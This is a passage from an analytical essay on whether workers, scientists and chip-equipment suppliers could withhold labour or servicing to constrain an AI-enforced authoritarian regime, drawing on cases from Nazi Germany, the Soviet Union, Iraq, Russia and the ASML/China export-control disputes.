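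| Soviet false reporting | 22 to 25 percent of the plan on average | About three-quarters of the plan, if the rest was real | Unrealistic targets and late supplies |

In the industrial cases with percentage figures, the ruler still got more than half of the output it wanted, even if workers deliberately caused the entire shortfall. That would be enough for an AI-enforced regime that needed only a small share of its computers. The evidence is thinner for people who worked for Germany outside its borders. In 2002 Spoerer wrote that nobody had the slightest idea how many of these workers there were.

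### From lower output to concessions

A fall in output can help to defeat a regime that has a strong enemy. Scott cites an estimate that as many as 250,000 men deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War. Many slaves also fled or worked as little as they could, which deprived the Confederacy of food and revenue. They did not have to persuade Confederate leaders of anything, because the Union army could exploit the weakness. An AI-enforced regime at war with a well-armed rival could be vulnerable in the same way.

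When a regime has no outside enemy, workers need it to change its policies, and quiet resistance has sometimes achieved this. Chinese farmers spent nearly two decades hiding land and grain from the state, and Scott argues that the reforms of 1978 legalized much of what they were already doing. Hungarian peasants had kept 1.3 million acres out of official records by 1954, when the government began to relax its policy. The state had punished them heavily, imprisoning or interning more than 20 percent of the village population by 1953.

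Joseph Stalin responded very differently when Soviet farmers hid grain and killed their livestock in 1929 and 1930. He forced them into collective farms, and the deportations, executions and famine that followed killed ten million people, by an estimate Scott considers conservative. Farm production suffered badly, but the state controlled more of what was left. Stalin later accused the farmers of waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. The farmers could deny that they had meant to resist, but Stalin did not need proof to punish them.

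Stalin could send men to seize grain from people who hated him, but forcing an unwilling engineer to make a skilled repair would be harder. A regime might therefore have more reason to improve the engineer's conditions. Germany raised rations and pay for workers from the Soviet Union in 1944, at least on paper. According to Window on Eurasia (2020), Soviet camp officials also shortened the sentences of productive prisoners until Stalin ended the practice in 1938, and they paid prisoners wages in the early 1950s.

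These concessions mattered to hungry people, but the rulers chose which ones to make, and they chose those that would increase production. Forced laborers could not tell Germany that they would work faster if it withdrew from Poland, because anyone who made the offer would have admitted to the slowdown. Scott sees it as an advantage that everyday resisters "make no formal claims," since they can retreat by denying everything. But because they don't state their demands, a ruler has no way to know which concession would satisfy them.

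Workers can sometimes make demands anonymously. In the 1830s, English farm laborers came at night in disguise to demand that threshing machines be destroyed. Technicians under an AI-enforced regime might send an anonymous message or have exiles speak for them. But the regime would have to believe that whoever made the demand could end the slowdown. The technicians could prove this by all returning to normal work on an announced day. That would require much of the coordination that covert resistance lets people avoid, and it might show the regime who had taken part.

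## Scientists and engineers who withheld their expertise

A ruler can count trucks and tons of timber, but judging whether a scientist could have solved a problem sooner is much harder, because often only the scientist and a few colleagues know how hard the problem is. Experts might therefore be able to hold back with less risk than factory workers, and to deny a regime something it can't get elsewhere. In most known cases, though, the regime found someone else or eventually got the expert to work.

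| Who | What the state lost | Could it tell? | Who filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German physicists, 1939–45 | Perhaps some enthusiasm for a bomb | No | Nobody, but the project was also short of resources |
| Soviet engineers in prison, from 1938 | Nothing that anyone has measured | Partly, since the aircraft had to fly | The prisoners did the work themselves |
| Pyotr Kapitsa, 1945 | His work on the atomic bomb | Yes, he asked to leave | Igor Kurchatov's team |
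| Lev Landau, 1952–55 | Some effort, then all further weapons work | It knew his views but not how hard he worked | His colleagues |
| Hussain al-Shahristani, 1979 | His work on nuclear weapons | Yes, he refused | Jafar Dhia Jafar and thousands of others |
| Russian technology workers, since 2022 | About 100,000 residents in the first year | Yes | People who stayed, and emigrants working remotely |

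### Did Heisenberg hold back?

The German army began studying atomic weapons in September 1939, less than a year after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium atoms can split. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, became the project's most influential scientist. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg wanted it to succeed.

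The journalist Thomas Powers argues in *Heisenberg's War* (1993, reissued 2000) that Werner Heisenberg deliberately kept Germany's atomic project small by stressing its difficulties to officials. This fits Albert Speer's memory of a meeting in June 1942, where he was willing to pay for a large program but the physicists asked for so little that he offered them more. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose gives a less flattering explanation. According to Physics World's summary, he argues that Heisenberg had no clear idea of how much uranium a bomb needed until after the war. If so, Heisenberg could not have withheld that knowledge from officials during the war.

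In 1945 the British held Heisenberg, Hahn and eight other German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), by Jeremy Bernstein and David Cassidy, reproduces what they said on August 6, when they heard that Hiroshima had been bombed. Heisenberg at first suspected that the news was a bluff. Later that night he told Hahn that he had never calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and he then attempted the calculation.

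Each neutron that splits an atom of uranium-235 releases about two more, so some 80 doublings would split the atoms in a kilogram. Heisenberg treated this as one neutron taking 80 steps in random directions, each about 6 centimeters long. A random walk typically covers a distance equal to the step length times the square root of the number of steps, here 54 centimeters. A ball of uranium with that radius would weigh 13 tons, though Heisenberg said about one ton.

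The method is wrong because no single neutron has to stay inside for all 80 steps. A chain reaction grows as long as, on average, more than one neutron from each split atom splits another atom before escaping. A bare ball of about 50 kilograms is enough.

Heisenberg did not know about the microphones and had little reason to mislead Hahn, so he probably had no correct calculation ready. But Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms, and a German army report of February 1942 had given a range of 10 to 100. On August 14 he presented a much better calculation to his colleagues, evidently after only a week's work, though he had apparently not done it in nearly six years. Klaus Gottstein, who is more sympathetic to him, writes that Heisenberg had refrained from calculating a precise figure, and that the enormous cost of a bomb spared him a moral decision. On that reading, he avoided looking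 for the answer rather than hiding it from the regime, and no official could have detected this.

The evidence that the German physicists refused on moral grounds is weak. While captive at Farm Hall, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's protégé, said that they had not wanted to succeed "on principle." Hahn replied that he didn't believe it. In 1940, Weizsäcker had suggested to the army that a reactor could produce a new element for use in weapons. Max von Laue, who was also held at Farm Hall, wrote in 1959 that the group worked out its explanation in table conversations, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent, and that he heard no one mention ethics. Niels Bohr, whom Heisenberg visited in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, remembered him describing a serious German effort to build atomic weapons.

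Heisenberg could hardly have stopped the project alone. Fritz Houtermans proposed using plutonium in 1941, and Kurt Diebner ran a rival reactor group for the army. The project also lacked people and money. Karl Wirtz recalled that only one man had worked on the separation method that Wirtz thought the Americans had used. Heisenberg said that in 1942 he would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers. In a review of Mark Walker's recent history of the project, Reed (2025) lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the reasons the project failed.

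In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism working in Britain, estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 could make a bomb. Their figure was far too low, but it helped persuade Britain, and later the United States, to try to build one. Germany lost more by driving out physicists like them than through anything Heisenberg is known to have withheld.

Experts can most easily talk officials out of pursuing a weapon when nobody has ever built one. An engineer could not convince a regime that a power station was impossible to run if it had already run for twenty years.

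### Engineers who worked in prison

The Soviet Union showed that a state could lock up its engineers and still get good designs from them. In October 1937 the secret police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer. After he had spent about a year in an ordinary prison, they moved him and many of his arrested colleagues to a design bureau they ran inside the prison system, according to VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016).

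Tupolev's team designed a dive bomber, Vladimir Petlyakov's team designed a high-altitude fighter, and Vladimir Myasishchev's team designed a long-range bomber, according to All-Aero's *Petlyakov VI-100* (2025). Tupolev's aircraft became the Tu-2. Petlyakov's team turned its fighter into the Pe-2 dive bomber, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. At another prison bureau, in Kazan, Valentin Glushko and Sergei Korolev developed rocket engines to give the Pe-2 extra speed. After the war they worked on the rocket that launched the first satellite.

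The police who watched Tupolev's team knew nothing about aviation, according to HistoryNet, so in principle the prisoners could have deceived them easily. But the aircraft had to fly, and building a good one was the prisoners' best chance of release. The police freed Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. According to the Iofe Center, the police chief, Lavrenty Beria, asked Stalin in June 1943 to amnesty six imprisoned artillery designers who had distinguished themselves. The German invasion also gave many prisoners a reason to want the weapons to work.

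Some prisoners helped with surveillance. At Marfino, a prison institute in Moscow that worked on voice encryption, the linguist Lev Kopelev helped the police identify a man from a recorded phone call. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, also a prisoner there, lost interest in the work. In 1950 the authorities sent him to a labor camp, and the institute continued its work without him.

Arresting experts also cost the state some of their work. Korolev spent part of his sentence at a gold mine in Kolyma, where his training was useless. Harrison's *The Market for Inventions* describes the arrests of 1937 and 1938 as a complete break in Soviet rocket research. Yet the police came to see prison as a way to recruit. According to research by Asif Siddiqi, which David-Fox (2016) summarizes in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, they targeted people in useful professions, such as geologists for the mines. A regime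 short of turbine engineers could recruit them the same way, provided it could tell whether they were really trying.

### Why half-hearted work is hard to prove

Soviet officials had trouble judging even the designers they had not arrested. Between 1932 and 1946 they funded about 30 major projects on new kinds of aircraft engine, ten of them on steam engines. Only two of the 13 jet projects had produced a workable engine by 1946. Stalin told a designer that a plan could look attractive on paper and prove a failure only much later. In *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* (2003), Harrison writes that officials' hardest problem was verifying what people were really doing when they seemed to obey.

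To limit the risk, officials paid in installments, but this could lead them to pay for longer than planned. In Harrison's example, a project needs 100,000 rubles a year for two years and has a 25 percent chance of producing something worth 1 million. Officials approve it because the expected value, 250,000 rubles, is more than the total cost of 200,000.

Two years later there is no result, and the designers ask for a third year. Officials now put the chance of success at only 20 percent. But the first 200,000 rubles are gone whatever they decide, so they weigh just the next 100,000 against an expected value of 200,000, and they pay. On these numbers, they would keep paying until they thought the chance had fallen to 10 percent. An engineer who was secretly stalling could waste several years this way.

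Repair work gives a regime more chances to catch someone holding back. Suppose a committed engineer fixes a difficult fault within a week 60 percent of the time, and one who is holding back does so 30 percent of the time. If the regime starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a particular engineer is holding back, one failure raises that chance to 30 percent, which is hardly enough to justify jailing someone it needs. Five failures in a row raise it to 80 percent. An engineer who wanted to hold back without being caught would therefore fix most faults promptly and fail only at the ones that mattered most.

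A second team helps a regime tell whether experts are holding back, because it shows how hard the job is. According to Kozhevnikov's *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (1991), the Soviet atomic project gave similar tasks to two separate groups and compared their results. The comparison fails only if both groups hold back, and each would have to trust the other to do so. An AI system that could check a human engineer's diagnosis might serve as the second team.

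Stalin's government could also get more effort without knowing who was holding back. Harrison notes that the designers of the first Soviet atomic bomb expected medals if it worked and prison or execution if it didn't. The government also paid well, with engineers and technicians at one rocket institute earning about two and a half times the average industrial wage in 1941. Rewards and punishments that depend only on results make people work harder whatever they privately think, although they also punish people for bad luck.

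### Kapitsa and Landau

In 1934, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who had worked in Cambridge for 13 years, visited the Soviet Union, and the authorities refused to let him leave. He considered switching to physiology, but they objected, perhaps because they suspected him of avoiding anything useful to industry. They bought his laboratory equipment from Cambridge and built him an institute in Moscow. While he waited, he wrote to his wife that being unable to do research might drive him half mad. For someone like Kapitsa, withholding expertise meant giving up the work he most wanted to do.

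In August 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa joined the committee that ran the Soviet atomic bomb project under Beria. That autumn he wrote twice to Stalin asking to leave. He complained that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score, and proposed requiring a scientist's signature on administrators' orders.

According to a 1990 article in The New York Review of Books based on his published letters, Kapitsa objected to Beria's management of the bomb project and to copying the American approach, but not to the weapon. Many people later believed, however, that he had refused on principle to build it. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa was asking for more power over the project. If so, he threatened to withdraw his expertise unless scientists gained authority, and Stalin preferred to do without him.

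Stalin released Pyotr Kapitsa from the Soviet atomic bomb project in December 1945. Beria then asked to arrest him. Stalin refused, but in August 1946 Kapitsa lost his institute and his post as head of the oxygen industry. He worked in a small laboratory at his country house until after Stalin's death, and got the institute back in 1955. Igor Kurchatov's team, helped by intelligence about the American design, tested a Soviet bomb in August 1949.

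Kapitsa had used his value to the state more successfully when he asked for less. The police arrested the theorist Lev Landau in April 1938. A year later Kapitsa told the premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he needed Landau to explain some puzzling results with liquid helium. The police released Landau after having Kapitsa vouch for his behavior.

The physicist Lev Landau, who did calculations for Soviet nuclear weapons, is the clearest example of an expert who wanted to hold back. A 1957 secret police report, translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), describes him in 1952 as determined to do as little of this work as possible. He thought a sensible person should stay away from it but be very careful in refusing. In January 1953 he told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish, but that classified work gave him some influence.

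The police knew all this from informers and hidden microphones. Yet the same report says that Landau carried out his assignments in good faith, and the state gave him some of its highest awards. The police could learn his opinions this way, but not how much more work he could have done. After Stalin died, Landau withdrew from weapons work. When a minister called him in to discuss it in 1955, he talked his way out of it. The Soviet Union had tested its first thermonuclear bomb in 1953, and his colleagues went on to build larger ones.

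### A refusal in Iraq

Saddam Hussein's security police arrested Hussain al-Shahristani, the chief scientific adviser to Iraq's atomic energy commission, in December 1979. After they had tortured him, Saddam's half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti asked him to help build a nuclear weapon. Al-Shahristani refused outright and spent more than 11 years in prison, much of it in solitary confinement, before escaping during the Gulf War in 1991.

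Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had studied in Britain, spoke up for Shahristani, and the police detained him too. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in June 1981, while he was in custody. He left detention after about 20 months and agreed to lead a secret program to enrich uranium. Fear, anger at Israel and the chance to run a large scientific project could all have influenced him, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

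Thousands of people eventually worked on the program. By early 1991 it still had not enriched enough uranium for one bomb, but it used a difficult method and was poorly managed. Shahristani's help probably would not have solved those problems.

Iraqi scientists also had to consider their relatives. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview scientists outside Iraq and to take their families along. If the families had stayed behind, the Iraqi government could have held them hostage to keep the scientists from speaking freely.

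### When many experts refuse or leave

Kapitsa and Shahristani suffered heavily for leaving, but their departures stopped nothing because each had colleagues who could do similar work. A lone expert would have more power in a job that nobody else had mastered, but in most fields a refusal, like a strike, would need nearly everyone with the relevant skills to take part.

Scientists living under dictatorships have seldom organized a collective refusal to work. In democratic West Germany, 18 nuclear researchers, including Hahn, Heisenberg, von Laue and Weizsäcker, publicly declared in April 1957 that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. The government was annoyed but jailed nobody, and West Germany never built a bomb. It had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make one, so the declaration may have changed little. Venezuelan oil engineers did far more measurable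 damage when they walked out together in 2002, though Chávez stayed in power.

Emigration needs less coordination, because each person can decide alone. Many Russian technology workers left the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That December, the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of IT companies' staff, had gone abroad during the year and not returned.

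The researcher Johannes Wachs found a similar proportion among Russian programmers who had been active on the code-sharing site GitHub. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of them listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of programmers in similar countries nearby. Another 13.2 percent had hidden their location, so the share who left may have been higher. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

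Russia lost less of their work than these figures suggest. Shadayev said that about 80 percent of the specialists abroad still worked for Russian companies. Many had left to avoid the draft or sanctions and had no particular wish to weaken the state. To keep other specialists from leaving, the government gave IT companies tax breaks and offered their staff cheaper mortgages and deferred military service.

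The Russian economy grew in 2023 and 2024, and its factories produced more drones and missiles than before the war. They might have produced even more if nobody had left, but nobody has separated the effect of the exodus from the effects of sanctions, military spending and a general labor shortage.

Emigrants can also take their skills to a competitor, as Frisch and Peierls did. When the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold its Russian business in 2024, about 1,300 employees stayed with the part outside Russia, which is now called Nebius and builds data centers for AI. China's chip industry has also gained from former ASML engineers. An AI-enforced regime could close its borders to prevent such losses, but it would have to get good work out of people who had wanted to leave, as the Soviet government did with Kapitsa.

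## Equipment makers' engineers and remote shutdown of chipmaking tools

A regime can close its borders to keep its own engineers, but an advanced fab also needs people, parts and software from equipment makers in other countries. If one of those companies withdrew its support, the regime could not restore it by arresting someone. But the company or its government would decide whether to withdraw, and the company's engineers might have little say.

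### What fabs get from their suppliers

Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and one Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, make much of the equipment that fabs use alongside ASML's lithography machines. Applied, Lam and Tokyo Electron are known mainly for machines that deposit and etch material, and KLA for machines that inspect wafers for defects.

A chipmaker usually buys a service contract along with a machine. Under the contract, the supplier provides spare parts and software updates and sends field engineers, some of whom work at the same fab every day. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its total sales.

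Besides operating the machine, the software corrects the settings for later exposures, using other instruments' measurements of the printed wafers. ASML says its machines could not make the smallest features without the software. A fab that lost support could presumably keep using the version it had, but its own staff would have to fix any bugs and adapt the software to new chips.

Older machines need less help. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, many with a second owner. Most are deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines or even older types, which use longer-wavelength light than EUV machines. DUV machines still print most of the layers in microchips.

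EUV machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts. A regime that took over TSMC's fabs and kept the staff could continue that maintenance, but it would still run out of spare parts.

Suppliers also need their customers. Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022) shows that China provided 33 percent of Applied Materials' revenue, 31 percent of Lam's and 29 percent of KLA's before the United States tightened its export rules that October. Companies with that much to lose are unlikely to abandon a country unless a government forces them to.

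### The reported remote shutoff

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan (*ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, Bloomberg Law, 2024). Two of its anonymous sources said American officials had privately asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen to the fabs in an attack. Two others said ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down remotely. The Dutch had also run simulations of an invasion.

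ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The closest thing to a public confirmation came earlier, when Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. He may have meant only that the fabs can't run without foreign suppliers.

The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) and *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) went further than Bloomberg's sources by using the word "brick," slang for making a device permanently useless. The sources described a forced shutoff that ASML could carry out as part of its normal servicing and updates. Nobody has publicly explained whether ASML designed the shutoff for emergencies, whether anyone has tested it, who would order it, or whether engineers at the fab could reverse it.

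The remote shutoff might add little to the power ASML already has. If EUV machines soon fail without ASML's parts, the company could also stop them by refusing to ship parts, though somewhat later. The shutoff would mainly deny an invader the use of the machines until then.

Even if remote shutdown worked perfectly, existing servers would keep running, so the regime might not run short of computing for years. A strike by fab workers would take just as long to have an effect, but the workers would probably run out of food or end up in prison first. ASML could hold out for years, far longer than any striker, because its staff in the Netherlands would still draw their salaries and the company would lose only sales.

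### When the engineers left China

New US rules partly tested these ideas in October 2022. They required a license to supply or support equipment for making advanced chips in China and restricted what American citizens could do there. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, was one of the first companies affected. The license requirement covered its chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*.

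Suppliers began to leave within about a week, Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff from YMTC and paused upgrades to its tools, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. Lam told its American employees to stop serving customers across China, and KLA stopped servicing production lines for advanced chips there, according to S&P Global. YMTC also let several core employees with American citizenship resign to avoid breaking the rules, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022).

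TrendForce thought YMTC might fail to catch up with its foreign rivals, and Tom's Hardware predicted in a headline that the company would stop making 3D NAND, the stacked flash memory that is its main product.

YMTC survived, though no public figures show how much output it lost. In April 2026 American lawmakers still considered it important enough to name in a bill that would restrict it further. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that some fabs had kept running normally after other equipment makers stopped servicing their tools. He did not identify the fabs. Fouquet was arguing against a ban that would cost ASML money, so he had a reason to emphasize cases where withdrawing service had not stopped a fab.

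Chinese companies also kept improving their chips. In 2023 Huawei released a smartphone with a processor made with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers. But people involved in China's chip program told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Production seems to have continued under the restrictions but become harder to expand and improve.

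It is hard to say how much of this the missing engineers caused. The same rules cut off new equipment, which would have slowed the fabs even if every engineer had stayed. The rules also left some help in place, because they applied mainly to advanced production and to Americans. A fab with its own experienced technicians and some remaining service is much better off than one that has lost both.

The withdrawal also cost the suppliers money. Applied expected to lose $250 million to $550 million in sales in a single quarter. Rhodium Group estimated that the rules would cost Applied, Lam and KLA a combined $1.4 billion to $5 billion of the $15.6 billion they had been earning in China.

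The engineers who left did not choose the policy and had no demands of their own. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported in 2022 that suppliers had stopped installation and maintenance because of controls on Americans. Even an engineer who sympathized with YMTC had to leave. If one had walked out in protest a month earlier, Lam or KLA could have sent a colleague instead.

### The dispute over servicing in 2026

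Governments have since paid more attention to repairs. The Dutch government already required a license to export specially designed parts, software and technology for servicing ASML's more advanced machines. In September 2024 it extended the requirement to some older lithography machines because they too could help make chips for military use.

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further by tightening controls on fabs run by five Chinese companies: YMTC, Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. Its restrictions would cover servicing and technical support, according to the summary in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the servicing clause as critical.

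The bill would also give allied countries 150 days to adopt the same controls, according to Tom's Hardware. After that, Washington could impose the restrictions on their companies itself. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament that the Netherlands objected to American law applying to Dutch exports in this way.

The bill's original House text from the U.S. Congress required licenses for both exports and servicing, and the Dutch minister understood it to mean that officials would normally refuse them. A House committee approved the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June seems milder, because it would still require a license for servicing but would apply the presumption of refusal only to exports. In late November a ban on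 servicing was still only a proposal, 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) reported.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. But Fouquet says another company would start servicing ASML's machines as soon as ASML left, and that ASML would no longer know their condition. They could both be partly right, since substitute technicians might keep a machine running but get fewer good chips out of it each year.

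IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. China accounted for 33 percent of the company's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

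Some evidence supports Dassen's prediction. 快科技 reports that Chinese fabs are building up their own maintenance teams. *ASML en danger ?* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that a Chinese state company has begun to assemble DUV machines and hopes to deliver some in 2026. 快科技 makes the stronger claim that Shanghai Micro Electronics' most advanced DUV machine passed its acceptance tests in 2025 and is now in mass production. Neither account shows how well such machines perform in a working fab.

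A supplier's threat to leave weakens as the customer prepares for it. British ministers stockpiled coal after the miners beat them, and a regime that had once lost a supplier's field engineers would have good reason to train replacements and collect spare parts. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth elements, which ASML needs for the magnets in its machines, then suspended the rules for a year under a trade agreement with the United States.

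### A prototype built by former employees

China is also trying to replace ASML's most advanced machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine early that year, relying on former ASML engineers who reverse-engineered the company's technology. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

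The prototype is crude and much larger than ASML's machines, which are already the size of a school bus. Its biggest weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain anything as good as the mirrors Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. The team has found other parts more easily, by salvaging them from older ASML machines and buying them secondhand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer.

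Recruiting engineers was cheap compared with buying the equipment. A program China launched in 2019 to attract chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. At $700,000 each, bonuses for a hundred engineers would total $70 million, less than a third of the $250 million price of one EUV machine. Many of the recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. They worked under false names, even among former colleagues who recognized them.

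According to Reuters' sources, reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. They had power as individuals, since refusing the bonus could have delayed the project. But the Chinese government only had to recruit enough of them, so ASML was protected only if almost all of them refused. Their knowledge also becomes less exclusive as they share it. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera over each desk records how they do it.

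If the prototype makes chips in 2030, China will have taken about 11 years from the start of its recruitment drive. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing the technology works.

Eleven years is a long time to replace the machines, but a regime could start the work before anyone cut it off, as China did. If it started only on the day it lost its last source of new chips, it would have 37 percent of its AI chips left when its own machines were ready, assuming a yearly failure rate of 0.09. At a rate of 0.30, it would have 4 percent. With 37 percent, it could probably still watch its most active opponents, but with 4 percent it might have collapsed.

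A country could shorten the wait by obtaining a complete EUV machine. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, repeatedly raised concerns with ASML that one had reached China (Zafar, 2026, *ASML May Have Shipped Banned Machine To China Says US Government*). ASML denied it, and had earlier told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer there. In a reply dated July 10, the Dutch minister said the authorities saw no reason to take enforcement action at that point (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

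### Whose leverage it is

Companies and governments control almost all of this leverage. The US government decided that engineers should leave YMTC, and Dutch officials decide which spare parts need a license. ASML's field engineers could try to act on their own, but the company has thousands of other support staff and could send some of them instead unless most refused together.

Governments also use this leverage for their own purposes. The United States restricted China's fabs to limit a military and commercial rival. The MATCH Act applies to countries that Washington considers a concern, but according to the summary from the Office of Sen. Ricketts (2026), it exempts fabs there that American or allied companies control. An AI-enforced regime that was friendly to Washington, or a good customer, might keep its service contracts however it treated its people.

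A regime in the United States could order Applied, Lam and KLA, which are based there, to keep its fabs running. It would still need ASML, and the Dutch government could in principle refuse to let ASML help. But the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to limit ASML's sales to China, largely with success, and ASML has sites in California and Connecticut that a regime could seize. If one regime or a close alliance ruled all the countries where the main suppliers are based, no outside government could order them to withdraw. Only the suppliers' employees could then refuse, and they would face the same threats and temptations as other workers under the regime.

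Some regimes might not need the newest chips. In *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, Liu (2026) sees a limit to how far Chinese chipmakers can go with older equipment, but that limit matters most to a country competing with the best AI systems abroad. Software that recognizes faces and tracks phones can run on older chips. But older chips use more electricity for the same work, so a regime that relied on them would need its power station operators even more.

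## Monitoring and deskilling before automation is complete

A regime that still needed its power station operators could try to weaken them without replacing them. It could detect slowdowns and stop strikes before they began, redesign the work to require less skill, or have AI talk untrained people through each repair. If any of these methods worked well enough, the operators would lose their leverage while they still had their jobs.

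### Catching slowdowns and organizers

Coal miners were militant partly because they worked underground with little supervision. Workers in a data center or power station have much less privacy. Software can record when a fault appears, who takes the job and when the machine is running again. A regime could then compare each repair with the same worker's earlier ones.

Suppose a technician normally takes four hours over a certain repair, give or take two, and starts averaging five. A single five-hour repair would be within the normal range, but chance alone would produce a five-hour average over 16 repairs only about one time in forty. At one repair a day, 16 repairs would take about three weeks. If 16 technicians slowed down together, the software could detect it on the first day.

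This works for jobs that people repeat often. An engineer who saw a similar fault once a month could stall for more than a year before the pattern showed. As with the wartime slowdowns, the records would show that work had slowed but not why, so a regime that punished slow work would sometimes lock up an honest engineer it needed.

Monitoring alone does not prevent people from organizing. Amazon tracks the pace of its warehouse staff through their handheld scanners, and workers at its warehouse on Staten Island, New York, still voted for a union in 2022. But those workers had a legal right to campaign, whereas an AI-enforced regime could read workers' messages, work out who was meeting whom, and arrest the organizers early.

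Evidence from China suggests that AI can help a government prevent protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. Police bought more of the software after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show its effect. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. Weather that favored unrest had less effect where police already owned more of the software.

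An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition, a fairly large difference between places, reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about half. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by half or more, while cameras alone had no effect. Software bought by other government agencies made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just a sign of richer or better-run cities.

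Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small step toward a regime that needs fewer people to enforce its rules. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. Most of their data are also from the 2010s, when the software was much weaker than it is now.

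Their results apply better to crowds than to strikes. Facial recognition can identify someone at a demonstration, but a power station operator can strike by staying at home, and managers already know who is missing. Surveillance would matter more beforehand, while operators were finding out whether their colleagues would join them. The thousands of workers in a large fab could hardly arrange a strike without leaving a trail of messages. A dozen people on the same shift could talk in person, though a regime could put microphones in the control room.

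### Making experts easier to replace

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a publisher who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that managers deliberately separate planning work from doing it. They collect what skilled workers know and hand back instructions for small tasks that almost anyone can learn. Labor becomes cheaper, and workers who know only their own step find it harder to set the pace or threaten to leave. Braverman called this the degradation of work, and later writers usually call it deskilling.

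Critics replied that Braverman had underestimated how much workers resist and how many skilled jobs new technology creates. Deskilling makes workers easier to replace, but a sudden stoppage can still do as much damage, as it did on the assembly lines that Silver describes.

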